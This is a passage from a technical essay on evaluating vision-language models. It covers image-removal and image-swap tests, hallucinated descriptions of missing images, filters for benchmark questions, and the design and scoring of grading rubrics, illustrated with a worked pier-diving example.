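*Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (Nam, Fensore and colleagues, 2026) seems to point the other way, as it found that models' answers and explanations mostly agreed. Four small open models had to classify breast density and assign a BI-RADS category, the standard code for a radiologist's assessment of a mammogram. Each model chose an option and then explained the choice in one sentence. A script extracted the category the explanation supported and compared it with the correct one.

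On RSNA, one of the two datasets, the answer and the explanation usually supported the same category, but for BI-RADS that category was usually wrong. Both were wrong in 56% of cases for the best model and 92% for the worst. When most answers are wrong, the overall rate of agreement is a poor measure of how often correct answers have matching explanations.

The published figures allow an estimate for the correct BI-RADS answers alone. The table covers responses whose explanation the script could interpret.

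| Model | RSNA: answers correct | RSNA: correct answers with wrong reasoning | EMBED: answers correct | EMBED: correct answers with wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 42% | about 19% | 37% | about 57% |
| Lingshu-7B | 12% | about 3% | 10% | about 71% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 4% | roughly a quarter | 15% | at least 85% |
| InternVL3-8B | 8% | about 0% | 5% | about 70% |

On EMBED, the other dataset, more than half of every model's correct answers came with an explanation that supported a different category. The rates on RSNA are much lower, though the figure for Qwen2-VL-7B is very uncertain because so few of its answers were correct. All four models did worse on BI-RADS than a program that always chose the most common category, so many of their correct answers may have been luck.

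The script identifies "wrong reasoning" only by the category given in the explanation and never checks the description against the mammogram. For example, InternVL3-8B correctly answered BI-RADS 0 (incomplete assessment) for one image. Its explanation also gave BI-RADS 0 but described the breast as normal, which would be BI-RADS 1. Because the two categories match, the script doesn't flag the explanation. Nam and colleagues say that such mismatches between findings and category are routine, so the share of correct answers with a bad description is probably higher than the table shows. The script also makes mistakes. It agreed with a human reader on 81% of 120 explanations, so differences of a few points don't mean much.

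### Explanations written after the fact

One objection to all of these studies is that the written explanation may have played no part in producing the answer. Uppaal and colleagues point out that a model can go straight from its internal representation of the image to an answer and write the reasoning as a justification. This is very plausible in the mammography study, because the prompt asked for the answer first and an explanation written later can't have influenced it. Jin's prompt and the *VRIQ* prompt asked for the description first, so the description could have influenced the answer, but a reasoning model may have worked out the answer before it began the visible description.

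Experiments suggest that a model's description of an image sometimes affects its answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models* (2026) reports a correlation above 0.96 between hallucination rates in models' reasoning and in their final answers, and concludes that invented details spread from one to the other. The correlation alone can't establish this, because a confusing image would cause errors in both. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) provides more direct evidence from an experiment in which researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro misleading reasoning to continue from. The model sometimes accepted the false claims about the image and sometimes corrected them and answered correctly.

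Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Thinking with Multiple Images*, tested how descriptions of scans affect GPT-5's diagnoses. Its accuracy rose by 42 points when they gave it an expert's summary of the scans, but fell by between 7 and 9.5 points when it had to write its own descriptions first and then use them. So descriptions can change answers, and GPT-5 diagnosed more accurately from the scans directly than with its own descriptions. That could also explain why Claude Opus 5 did so well on puzzles it had described badly.

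Correcting the false sentences has mixed effects on accuracy. Uppaal and colleagues used a stronger model to find unfaithful sentences and had the original model rewrite them. This cut the UPR by about four fifths for both ThinkLite-VL and OpenVLThinker on MMVP. ThinkLite-VL's accuracy rose from 35.0% to 39.7%, but OpenVLThinker's fell from 50.7% to 47.7%. This suggests that false descriptions were not the main cause of wrong answers, since correcting them would otherwise have improved both models substantially.

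Some models zoom in on parts of the image before answering, which leaves evidence other than text that can't be a justification written after the answer. *From Illusion to Intention* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) reports that DeepEyes, one such model, answered 89.1% of questions correctly on a visual search benchmark, but its zooming was only 57% accurate. Still, a zoom into the wrong area doesn't prove that the answer was a guess, because the model had also seen the whole image.

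The objection therefore limits what a false description proves about the model, but the description is still a fault in the response. However the model arrived at "no", someone who reads answer C might let a child swim, believing that a lifeguard is on duty. But C doesn't show that the model overlooked the sign. The model may have read NO DIVING and then added a lifeguard because piers often have one.

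A true description doesn't prove that the answer came from the image, either. Miki and colleagues warn that a model can infer a plausible finding from the question's text, happen to be right, and get a high rating from radiologists.

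## Testing whether the image was needed

A model can guess a true description as well as a correct answer. To find out whether it used the photograph, the evaluator has to ask again with the image missing or changed. This is the image-removal test, and in its full form it takes five runs of the same questions:

1. Ask each question with its own image.
2. Send exactly the same prompts without the images. The accuracy that remains comes from the text of the questions, from luck, or from memory of a published benchmark.
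3. Send the prompts with a blank image, random noise or an unrelated photograph. This shows what the model answers by default when the image carries no useful information.
4. Swap in a real image of the same kind for which a different answer is correct. A model that relies on the image should change its answer. A second swap, to an image with the same correct answer, shows how often the model changes its answer just because the picture is new.
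5. Tell the model that the image is missing and ask for its best guess. Comparing this with the second run shows whether the model does better when it assumes there is an image.

In the pier example, "no" is a good guess because many piers forbid diving. Suppose that five different models wrote the five answers. The evaluator asks each of them again without the photograph, and then with a photograph of another pier, where the sign reads DIVING ALLOWED. The final answers might be:

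| Model that wrote | Original photo (correct: no) | No photo | Swapped photo (correct: yes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | no | yes |
| B | no | no | no |
| C | no | no | yes |
| D | no | says there is no photo | yes |
| E | yes | yes | yes |

Four models are right about the original photograph, and three of them give the same answer without it. Swapping the photograph distinguishes A from B, which removing it does not, because B's model says "no" whatever the sign says. C's model changes its answer to match the sign, even though it invented a lifeguard. E's model is right about the swapped photograph only because it always says "yes". The models for A, C and D are right about both photographs, but only A's also described the first one correctly.

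### Describing images that don't exist

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, wrote 200 questions about images that they never supplied. The set, Phantom-0, has ten questions in each of 20 categories, from chest X-rays to number plates. They sent the questions to leading models of late 2025 without mentioning that the images were missing. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas number plate, BYR 3342. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle. When the prompt also told the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, a common instruction in evaluations, most of them confidently described missing images 90% to 100% of the time.

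Asadi and colleagues call such a response a mirage. Their judge, GPT-5, counted a response as one if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed uncertainty, so a one-word answer counted as much as an invented radiology report. But *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) also found that models rarely point out missing images. It gave 28 models 1,116 science questions without their images, and only 9.2% of the responses said that necessary images were missing.

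### How much accuracy survives

Asadi and colleagues then ran four models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) on six benchmarks with and without the images or videos. Without the visual input, the models kept an average of 70–80% of the accuracy they had with it. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks at the upper end.

These ratios include lucky guesses. On yes/no questions, a model that scores 80% with images and guesses at random without them keeps 63% of its accuracy. On MicroVQA, a benchmark of 1,042 multiple-choice questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with images and 43.8% without, so it kept 71%. Random guessing scores 22%. After subtracting that from both scores, GPT-5.1 still kept 55%.

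Asadi and colleagues also say that for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was larger than the amount the images added, but their own counts show an exception. Gemini 3 Pro answered 32.1% of the MicroVQA questions correctly without images (335 questions) and 68.8% with them, so the images added 36.7 points. In *Science Edge Evaluation*, average accuracy fell from 35.5% to 21.0% without images, so the models kept 59% of their accuracy.

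Multiple-choice options can give away the answer. A language model wrote the first version of the options for *MicroVQA* (2025), and GPT-4o scored 93% without the images because many of the wrong options were implausible or too vague. The questions had to be rewritten to lower this score.

Models can score even higher without the images after training on a benchmark's question style. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it beat all the frontier models they tested and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. This is strong evidence that the ReXVQA questions contain cues to their answers. It is weaker evidence about the frontier models, which hadn't had the same training on those cues.

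Finally, Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and that it should guess. Its accuracy was lower with this warning than without it on all three benchmarks they tried. On one of them, MMMU-Pro, it did better without the warning in 23 of 30 subjects and worse in five. They conclude that when a model answers as if an image were there, it uses cues that it doesn't use when told to guess. The warning might instead just make the model more cautious. Either way, evaluators who ask a model to guess in order to find questions answerable from the text alone will probably miss some.

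In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) suggest that mirages come from two mechanisms. The model either answers directly from patterns in the text or forms something like an internal representation of an image that isn't there. They could predict from two models' internal activity which responses were mirage-like, but they leave a causal test of the two mechanisms to future work. If they are right, rewriting the questions would help only with the first mechanism.

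### Filtering out the questions that don't need an image

Asadi and colleagues propose a filter called B-Clean. Each model in the comparison first answers the whole benchmark without images. The evaluator then deletes every question that at least one model got right and tests the models on the remaining questions with images. In their test on three models and three benchmarks, the filter deleted about three quarters of the questions.

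Luck alone would delete many of them. If each of three models guesses independently and has a probability p of being right, the share of questions that at least one of them gets right is

1 − (1 − p)³

With five options, p is 0.2 and luck would delete 49% of the questions. MedXpertQA-MM, a benchmark of medical exam questions with images, has five options per question (Zuo, Qu and colleagues, 2025, *MedXpertQA*). MicroVQA's random baseline of 22.0% implies an average of between four and five options. Asadi and colleagues used the four-option version of MMMU-Pro, which has a random baseline of 24.9% (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024, *MMMU-Pro*). The standard version has up to ten options, and luck would delete only 34% of its questions.

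| | MicroVQA | MedXpertQA-MM | MMMU-Pro (four options) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted if all three models guess | 53% | 49% | 58% |
| Deleted by B-Clean | 77.0% | 74.3% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.1, before and after | 61.5% → 15.4% | 65.5% → 41.1% | 76.0% → 67.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, before and after | 63.5% → 22.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, before and after | 68.8% → 23.2% | 77.8% → 52.3% | 81.0% → 72.8% |

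The models scored much better than chance without images, so luck doesn't fully explain their scores. But GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA, below the 22% expected from guessing, and a lack of visual ability can't explain that. B-Clean keeps only the questions that the models answered wrongly without images. If a model tends to favour the same wrong option when it sees the image, it will score below chance on these questions.

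The filter also discards evidence that the models use images. Gemini 3 Pro's scores imply that it answered about 661 of the 802 deleted MicroVQA questions correctly with images, compared with only 335 without them. So it got at least 326 of the deleted questions right with the image and wrong without it. B-Clean deleted these because another model had answered them correctly without the image, perhaps by luck.

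After filtering, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped second and third place on two of the three benchmarks. They were then about five questions apart on MMMU-Pro and ten on MedXpertQA-MM, differences that could easily be chance. Gemini 3 Pro came first every time. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the filtered scores as absolute measures.

Other filters depend less on luck. *MMGist* (2026) averages five models' accuracy without images and deletes a question if the average is above 50%, or 80% for yes/no questions. That removed 40.7% of its pool. *VMMU* (2025), a Vietnamese benchmark, tried deleting only the questions that all five of its commercial models got right without images. This is very cautious, since it keeps questions that four of the five models answered correctly without images. It removed 497 questions, about a fifth of the total, and the ranking stayed the same.

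Evaluators can also check whether a filter does more than shrink the benchmark. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) deleted 54% of the questions in a video benchmark, which widened the gap between scores with and without vision from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Deleting the same share at random left the gap at 12.4. Evaluators could check B-Clean by repeating the image-free run on the surviving questions. By design, all the models scored zero on these in the first run, so any points they score in the second would come from luck or from cues the filter missed.

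However, these filters become less effective as newer models appear. Yue and colleagues had already removed the questions that at least three of four language models could usually answer without images, yet the three models in the B-Clean test still scored 45–50% on MMMU-Pro without images. The same happens with text benchmarks. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes a set of legal questions filtered until Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 20.4% when it saw the options but not the question. GPT-5.6 then scored 51.5% on the same items.

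### Swapping X-rays

Lower accuracy without an image can also be misleading, because it depends on what the model says by default. Lotfinia and colleagues replaced chest X-rays with noise or a photograph of a cat. Three models that did use X-rays answered "no" whenever they answered at all, so their accuracy simply equalled the share of questions whose correct answer was "no". (One of them often refused on sensible grounds, pointing out that the cat photograph contained no chest.)

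Their main test therefore swapped in another patient's X-ray. The same three models changed 48–54% of their correct answers when the new patient differed on the finding in question, and 22–26% when the new patient didn't. So these models used the image, but about half the time they kept an answer that the new image had made wrong. A fourth model, Mistral-Small-4, changed about 15% of its answers after either swap, so its changes had little to do with the finding. The fifth, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered "yes" to every question.

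A language model that received only the questions scored 55.3% overall, beating two of the five vision-language models. It scored 91.8% on a set of questions in which every finding was present, where always answering "yes" would score 100%. A claim that a model outperforms radiologists means little until someone has checked what a constant answer would score, which depends on how many of the X-rays have the finding. On 200 X-rays, half with the finding and half without, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the AI systems scored between 50% and 73%. On 80 X-rays that all had the finding, LLaVA-Med-7B scored 100% and beat all three radiologists who read them, but always answering "yes" would also have scored 100%.

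*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models* (Kale and Bajwa, 2026) found that a model can give the same answer for every image and still explain it convincingly. The study tested five open models on seven chest X-ray findings. For pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), it used 432 X-rays with the condition and 432 without. HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "no" to all 864, with explanations that named the signs of a collapsed lung and described them as absent, without hedging. On the same images, MedGemma detected 38% of the cases and Lingshu 67%.

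The two failing models could still pick up some information from X-rays. HuatuoGPT-Vision detected 64% of cases of another finding, infiltration, and its average over all seven findings hid its zero on pneumothorax. Kale and Bajwa could also recover information about pneumothorax from both models' internal activity. A swap test shows whether the image affects the answer, but a model may register something in the image without reporting it.

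A blank image would have been a poor test here because all five models answered "no" to it. A model that correctly answers "no" for a healthy X-ray and also answers "no" for a grey rectangle may or may not have examined the X-ray. Replacing the healthy X-ray with one that shows a collapsed lung is much more informative.

Responses to swapped images need careful scoring. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) tell their judge what the model was shown, so that it doesn't penalise the model for pointing out that the picture is wrong. Even with this allowance, ten models produced mirages for between 45% and 88% of blank or wrong images before any retraining. Responses to wrong images of the right kind were the hardest to score, with two people disagreeing about 46 of 140 cases, compared with 13 of 140 for blank images.

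### What a rubric can detect

Asadi and colleagues argue that a model's written reasoning can't prove that it used the image, because models write the same kind of description with or without one. *OPENMEDREASON* (Baghbanzadeh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) seems to find the opposite. Its benchmark has about 1,500 medical questions, each with a checklist of facts that good reasoning should include. The items cover what the image shows, general medical knowledge, and links between the evidence and the answer. A judge checks whether the model's reasoning mentions each item and gets it right.

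They then replaced every image with a blank one. Accuracy fell by about a quarter for all five models, while the checklist score fell by 30–51%. Scores on the checklist items about the image fell by 41–76%, while scores on the medical knowledge items fell by only 19–26%. One would expect this pattern if the checklist responds to missing visual evidence.

The larger fall in the checklist score is weaker evidence than it seems, because the questions are multiple-choice or two-way, and guessing limits how far accuracy can fall. If guessing gives 25% accuracy, the models lost 36–48% of their accuracy above that level, and for three of the five this is more than they lost on the checklist. The results in *Mr.LHDR* (2026), a benchmark of long research tasks, are similarly ambiguous. Without the image, one model's checklist score fell from 39.3% to 26.9%, which is more points but a smaller share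 than its fall in accuracy from 7.8% to 3.9%.

The two findings are compatible because Asadi and colleagues describe a single response, while Baghbanzadeh and colleagues describe the average change over a whole benchmark, which they could measure only by removing the images. With a blank image, four of their five models still kept more than half of their score on the items about the image. Those models must have inferred many of the "observations" from the question. The checklist also rewards guessing over honesty, since a model that says the image is blank gets no credit for those items, while one that invents a plausible finding might.

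Without the image-removal test, a rubric can still detect false statements about the image, as long as the judge has the image or a reliable description of it. It would catch C's lifeguard and D's fourth boat, and it would fail the two pneumothorax models on all 432 X-rays that showed a collapsed lung. On the other 432, "no" is correct and a description of fully inflated lungs may well be true, so the rubric would pass many of those responses even though the models would have said "no" to any X-ray.

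A rubric can't distinguish a true statement that the model read off the image from one it guessed. If A's model had guessed that the sign reads NO DIVING, its answer would get full marks. Applying the rubric again to the model's answer for the swapped photograph, where the sign reads DIVING ALLOWED, would expose the guess, because the model would still answer NO DIVING.

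## Writing the criteria for a rubric

A rubric penalizes the invented lifeguard in answer C only if one of its criteria covers things that aren't in the photograph. Someone who only lists what a good answer should contain will probably leave that criterion out. The criteria therefore determine which errors count, much as the match rule does for short answers.

### General criteria and question-specific criteria

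The simplest rubric scores every answer on the same few dimensions, such as correctness, grounding in the image, completeness, reasoning and relevance. Nobody has to write new criteria when questions are added to the benchmark.

*Decoupling Vision and Language* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses five dimensions to study how training a model on a specialised subject, such as dog breeds or radiology, affects its explanations. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gives yes-or-no verdicts on correctness and on "presence", or whether the response contains a genuine justification. It also rates the explanation from 0 to 5 for relevance to the question and the chosen answer, faithfulness to the image and prompt, and verbosity. For verbosity, a lower score is better.

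These dimensions revealed a failure that accuracy alone would have hidden. One model, whose language component was trained on short answers, identified 88.0% of the dogs correctly, the most of any model compared. But it justified only 2.4% of its answers, even though it was prompted to justify them. Wu and colleagues' proposed method, which trains only the image encoder, identified 85.1% of the dogs and justified 38.7% of its answers.

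In *Multi-modal, Multi-task, Multi-criteria Automatic Evaluation with Vision Language Models*, Oi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024) chose a different set of five criteria for their metric, HarmonicEval. Correctness is how accurately a text reflects the image and the input text, and completeness is whether it captures all the relevant and significant details. The other three (clarity, fluency and conciseness) concern the writing. Experts rated 1,200 model outputs on each criterion, with three raters per output. Ratings for correctness and completeness varied widely, but on most tasks the great majority of fluency ratings were 5 out of 5, even when the model had misunderstood the image.

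Answer C would get full marks for fluency too. Oi and colleagues keep the criterion because a correct but badly written text could otherwise score highly. That's reasonable for a general-purpose metric, but an evaluator comparing current models on factual questions will learn very little from the fluency score.

General criteria also leave the judge to decide what matters for each question, such as whether an answer about diving must mention the boats. A criterion written for the question can settle this in advance. In 2024, Lee, Kim and colleagues used 15,000 custom rubrics to train *Prometheus-Vision*, a vision-language model that acts as a judge. Each rubric named a criterion and described what a response had to do to earn each score from 1 to 5.

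*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses much shorter criteria. Its benchmark asks what a scene implies, such as whether a vehicle could fit between two parked cars. For each question, an annotator writes a reference answer and splits it into one or more yes/no criteria, all of which a response must meet. The 522 questions have 723 criteria in total, and 71.5% of the questions have only one. The reference answers average 67.5 words and the rubrics 25.3, so much of the explanation in a typical reference answer never becomes a criterion.

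Writing criteria this way takes a lot of work. Annotators wrote 3,466 questions with rubrics, and only 15.1% passed all three rounds of review. But most rejections were for faults in the question or its answer, so the rubrics account for only part of that work.

### Yes/no checks and graded scales

Wu and colleagues score faithfulness from 0 (hallucinated or contradictory) to 5 (fully consistent with the evidence), but their prompt doesn't describe the scores in between. Answer D reads the sign correctly and miscounts the boats, so one judge might reasonably give it 4 because the sign matters most, and another might just as reasonably give it 2 because half its details are wrong. A yes/no criterion such as "any number of boats given is right" leaves much less room for disagreement.

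*Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) argues that model judges are far more consistent on yes/no checks than on complicated instructions. Its benchmark, GAMUT, has 1,813 questions about photographs, mostly taken with smart glasses. Each question needs several facts to answer. A typical one asks what a dish is, what goes into it and how to prepare it.

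The GAMUT judge gives each check one of four verdicts: meets, partially meets, missing or contradicts. "Partially meets" is for answers that are right but imprecise, such as one that names a plant's genus but not its species. Separating "missing" from "contradicts" is more important, because with a plain "no", an answer that leaves out a fact would get the same verdict as one that gets it wrong.

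Guo and colleagues are stricter and tell their judge to give no credit for near misses or hedges, so "Probably not" might well fail as an answer to the pier question. Whether it should fail depends on how people will use the answer, so the rubric's author should decide rather than the judge.

Graded scales make more sense for qualities without a natural pass mark, such as clarity, but every level needs a description. A better faithfulness scale might give 5 if every statement about the photograph is true, 3 if the only errors don't affect the answer, and 0 if the reason for the answer is invented. D would then score 3 and C would score 0.

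The level descriptions also have to measure the quality the scale is named for. *From Images to Sentences through Scene Description Graphs using Commonsense Reasoning* (2015) asked crowd workers to rate the "correctness" of image descriptions, but the levels run from "no relevance to the image" to "relates perfectly". A sentence about four boats at a pier could score well on this scale because it relates closely to the photograph, even though it is wrong.

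### Who writes the criteria, and from what

People wrote all the criteria for the Sixth Sense benchmark. For GAMUT, Gemini 3.1 Pro researched each question on the web, drafted a rubric and checked its own sources. Chen and colleagues found that a general pool of annotators couldn't improve on these drafts, so a small, specially trained team revised them. The finished rubrics average 15.2 checks per question, and 94% of the checks cite a web source.

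One risk of this method is that a model may fill the rubrics with facts it would mention itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro also came first of the fourteen models on GAMUT. Claude Opus 4.8, as an alternative judge, produced the same ranking and almost the same scores, which is good evidence that the Gemini judge didn't favour its own answers. But both judges used the same rubrics, so the comparison can't reveal bias in the rubrics. A better test would be to have another model draft rubrics for a sample of the questions.

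A draft rubric can also be too narrow, as an example from *MISHAP-Bench* (Soi, Segalini and colleagues, 2026) shows. The benchmark tests models that answer questions about audio, and many of its questions contain a false assumption. Each rubric has the form "Hallucinated if … Grounded if …". Suppose a clip contains only a solo piano and the question asks which violin technique the player is using. A first draft might accept only responses that point out the mistake. It would then reject "I cannot identify a violin technique from this clip", even though that response invents nothing. The repaired version accepts either a correction or an admission of uncertainty, and still rejects invented details about a violin.

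To find such problems, Soi and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with human labels for 1,000 responses and revised the rubrics where the two disagreed. Agreement was 86.4%, 89.3% and 90.1% for three versions of the rubrics. Adding a rubric for each question raised agreement more than any other change to the judge. However, they measured agreement on the same responses they had used to revise the rubrics, and the annotators could see the rubrics while labelling. Agreement would probably be lower on new responses labelled by annotators who hadn't seen the rubrics.

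The writer's source material limits what the rubric can cover. Someone who has only the reference answer "no" can write a criterion about whether diving is allowed, but not one about the sign. A written description of the photograph helps with the sign. *Understanding AI Evaluation Patterns* (2025) has GPT models turn people's descriptions of images into questions that must each test one specific, objectively verifiable detail. That is a good rule, but the prompt also requires the models to reuse the exact words of the description. If the judge takes those words literally, it may fail an answer that says "jetty" instead of "pier", which is the same kind of false rejection that string matching produces.

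### Missing facts and invented facts

A criterion can test for expected content or for false content, and most rubrics that start from a reference answer only do the former. Chen and colleagues call the two measures recall and precision:

recall = expected facts that the answer includes / all expected facts

precision = true claims in the answer / all claims in the answer

If the only expected fact about the pier is that diving is forbidden, D has a recall of 100%. It makes three claims (diving is forbidden, the sign says NO DIVING, there are four boats), and two are true, so its precision is 67%. C also has a recall of 100%, but two of its three claims (those about the lifeguard and the flag) are false, so its precision is 33%.

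GAMUT measures recall in unusual detail. Many questions have no fixed list of facts that every good answer must include. If someone asks which dishes use an ingredient, two answers can name different dishes and be equally good. GAMUT's rubrics therefore include what Chen and colleagues call flexible lists. For a pool of seven dishes, one important check might require the answer to name at least two, and seven less important checks would each give credit for one dish. Other checks test whether the steps of a process are in the right order. Chen and colleagues report that 98% of the questions need more than a list of separate facts.

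But naming a dish outside the pool doesn't change the score, even if the dish doesn't exist. The "contradicts" verdict applies only when an answer conflicts with one of the checks, so it doesn't solve this problem.

The Sixth Sense benchmark instructs its judge to ignore incorrect extra details unless they contradict a criterion. One question asks whether a musician could touch the orchestra's director without standing up. Without seeing the scene, GPT-6-astra answered "No" and added that the director was too far away. It passed because the "No" satisfied the rubric's only criterion.

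*MISHAP-Bench* can list likely inventions in advance because its questions mention things that are absent. For example, asking about a violin in a piano recording is likely to lead models to describe a violin. The pier question has no such false premise, so nobody could have predicted that a model would invent a lifeguard.

The alternative is to start from the answer and check whatever it claims. An early version was CHAIR, which Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues introduced in 2018 in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*. It finds the objects that a caption mentions and compares them with the objects known to be in the photograph:

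CHAIR = mentioned objects that are not in the image / all mentioned objects

A second version gives the share of captions with at least one such object. CHAIR takes little compute, but it recognises only 80 types of object and their synonyms. Flags aren't on the list, so it would miss the red flag in C. It would also pass D, because boats are on the list and appear in the photograph, and CHAIR doesn't check how many there are.

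POPE (2023) avoids having to interpret captions by asking about objects directly. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) takes the same approach. It asks whether a part of an object is clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible, after researchers have removed an essential part. Direct questions are easy to score, but they don't check the answer the user received. The model behind C might correctly say there's no lifeguard when asked, but C would still mention one.

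FaithScore, which Jing, Li and colleagues introduced in 2023, checks the response itself and isn't limited to a list of objects. A language model splits the descriptive parts of the response into small factual claims, and a vision-language model checks each claim against the image. The score is the share of claims that are true. This would catch the lifeguard, the flag and the fourth boat if the vision-language model interprets the photograph correctly. Uppaal and colleagues count false perception sentences in a similar way.

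Claim checking can't detect omissions. The answer "This is a pier" gets a perfect score because its only claim is true, although it doesn't answer the question. GAMUT's results suggest how much the choice of measure can matter. GPT-4o contradicted only 3.4% of the checks, the second-lowest rate of the fourteen models, but missed 54.3% and finished eighth. Gemini 3.1 Pro contradicted slightly more (4.1%) but missed only 29.2% and finished first. The contradiction rate differs from precision because it ignores false claims that no check covers, but ranking by errors alone would clearly favour models that make fewer claims.

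A good rubric therefore needs criteria for both correctness and completeness. The 2015 study of image descriptions had a separate scale for thoroughness and told raters to ignore correctness when using it. *GAM-Agent* (2025), a system in which several models work together on a visual question, has one prompt for checking an answer's claims against the image and another for finding relevant details the answer left out.

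Criteria for expected content have to be specific to the question, because only the question determines what belongs in the answer. The evaluator can write a few of these for each question and add one general criterion against false statements, which can stay the same for every image.

### A rubric for the pier

The rubric for the pier question has four criteria, and the first two are essential:

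| | Criterion | Essential? |
|---|---|---|
| K1 | Says that diving is not allowed | yes |
| K2 | Any reason given is the sign | yes |
| K3 | Any words quoted from the sign are right | no |
| K4 | States nothing that the photo contradicts or does not show | no |

K2 covers "any reason given" instead of requiring that an answer "cites the sign". The second wording is an obvious first draft because the sign is the evidence, but it would fail B ("Diving is prohibited here"), which correctly answers the only question asked, whether diving is allowed. A rubric is supposed to prevent this kind of false rejection. With "any reason given", K2 still fails C, whose reason is the lifeguard.

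K4 needs a note for the judge. It doesn't apply to the yes/no answer itself or to words quoted from the sign, since K1 and K3 already cover those. Without the note, E would fail both K1 and K4 for saying "yes", and an answer that misquoted the sign would fail both K3 and K4. Assuming again that the water does look deep, the results are:

| Answer | K1 | K2 | K3 | K4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (real sign) | pass | pass | pass | pass |
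| B (no reason) | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| C (invented lifeguard) | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| D (wrong boat count) | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| E (wrong answer) | fail | fail | pass | pass |

C fails two criteria because the reason it gives isn't the sign and isn't in the photograph. These faults can occur separately. "No, because boats are moored here" would fail only K2, since the boats are in the photograph but don't show that diving is forbidden. D fails only K4 because it doesn't give its extra boat as a reason.

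Only answers A and D quote the sign, so the other three pass K3 because they had nothing to get wrong. An evaluator who wants to report how well models read signs should count those three as "not applicable". A reply of just "No" would also pass all four criteria. That's right for this question, but if users need an explanation, the prompt should ask for one and the rubric should add the criterion "gives a reason". Wu and colleagues' presence criterion is fair because their prompt tells the model to justify its answer.

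### Common faults and how to repair them

Most bad criteria sound sensible until someone tries them on real answers. The five pier answers are enough to expose several typical faults:

| Fault | Bad criterion | What goes wrong | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double-barrelled | "Says diving is not allowed and quotes the sign correctly" | B fails although its answer is right | Use K1 and K3 separately |
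| Overlapping | "Describes the boats correctly" and "gives the right number of boats" | D fails twice for one mistake | Keep only "anything said about the boats is right" |
| Unverifiable | "Read the sign before answering" | The response can't show what the model did | Use K3, and test image use by swapping the photo |
| Length-rewarding | "Describes the scene in detail" | D does better than B by adding boats | "Answers everything the question asks" |

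A double-barrelled criterion combines two requirements, so a failure doesn't show which one the answer missed. K4 has a mild form of this fault because it covers both visual errors and hallucinations. The verdict is still clear, since an answer with either fails, but an evaluator who wants to report the two separately would need to split K4 into "states nothing that the photo contradicts" and "states nothing that the photo does not show". D would fail the first and C the second.

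Overlap can be harder to spot in general dimensions. In the rubric Wu and colleagues use, a response without an explanation seems to score about 0 for faithfulness. The model that justified only 2.4% of its dog answers averaged 0.05 out of 5 for faithfulness. The average faithfulness score therefore depends on both how often a model explains its answers and whether those explanations are true.

Including answers without an explanation in the faithfulness average can change the comparison between models. On the dog questions, the new method averaged 1.13 for faithfulness and VILA-7B, a model without the specialised training, averaged 1.03. But VILA-7B justified only 26.7% of its answers, compared with 38.7% for the new method. If answers without a justification scored 0, the explanations themselves averaged about 3.9 for VILA-7B and 2.9 for the new method, so VILA-7B probably gave fewer but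 more faithful explanations. Rating faithfulness only where there is an explanation, and reporting separately how often there is one, would fix this.

Oi and colleagues point out that metrics designed for image captions tend to overvalue wordy answers when researchers use them for question answering. Rubric criteria can also end up rewarding length, because detailed answers look impressive. Flexible lists carry a similar risk, since each additional dish can earn credit and a wrong one outside the pool loses no points. For an open question, where a fuller answer is more useful, the remedy is to keep the credit and add a criterion like K4. For the pier question, there's no reason to give credit for extra detail.

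## Combining criteria into one score

Each answer gets four verdicts under the pier rubric, and most benchmarks would combine them into a single number. The formula determines how much an answer can make up for failing one criterion by passing others. With the same four verdicts, C, the answer with the invented lifeguard, can get more than half marks or zero, depending on the formula.

### Averages, gates and profiles

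Let v be 1 if an answer passes a criterion and 0 if it fails, and let n be the number of criteria. The plain average is the share of criteria passed:

S = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n

A weighted average gives each criterion a weight w, and the weights add up to 1:

S = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

A gate sets the whole score to zero if the answer fails any essential criterion. Otherwise the score is the average of the remaining criteria:

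S = G × (average of the non-essential criteria), where G = 1 if the answer passes every essential criterion and 0 if not

The fourth option is not to combine the criteria at all. A profile reports the share of answers that pass each one.

In the pier rubric, K1 (diving isn't allowed) and K2 (any reason given is the sign) form the gate, and K3 (quoted words are right) and K4 (nothing false or invented) determine the score. For the weighted average, suppose the evaluator assigns weights of 0.5 to K1, 0.2 each to K2 and K4, and 0.1 to K3.

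| Answer | Plain average | Weighted average | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (real sign) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B (no reason) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
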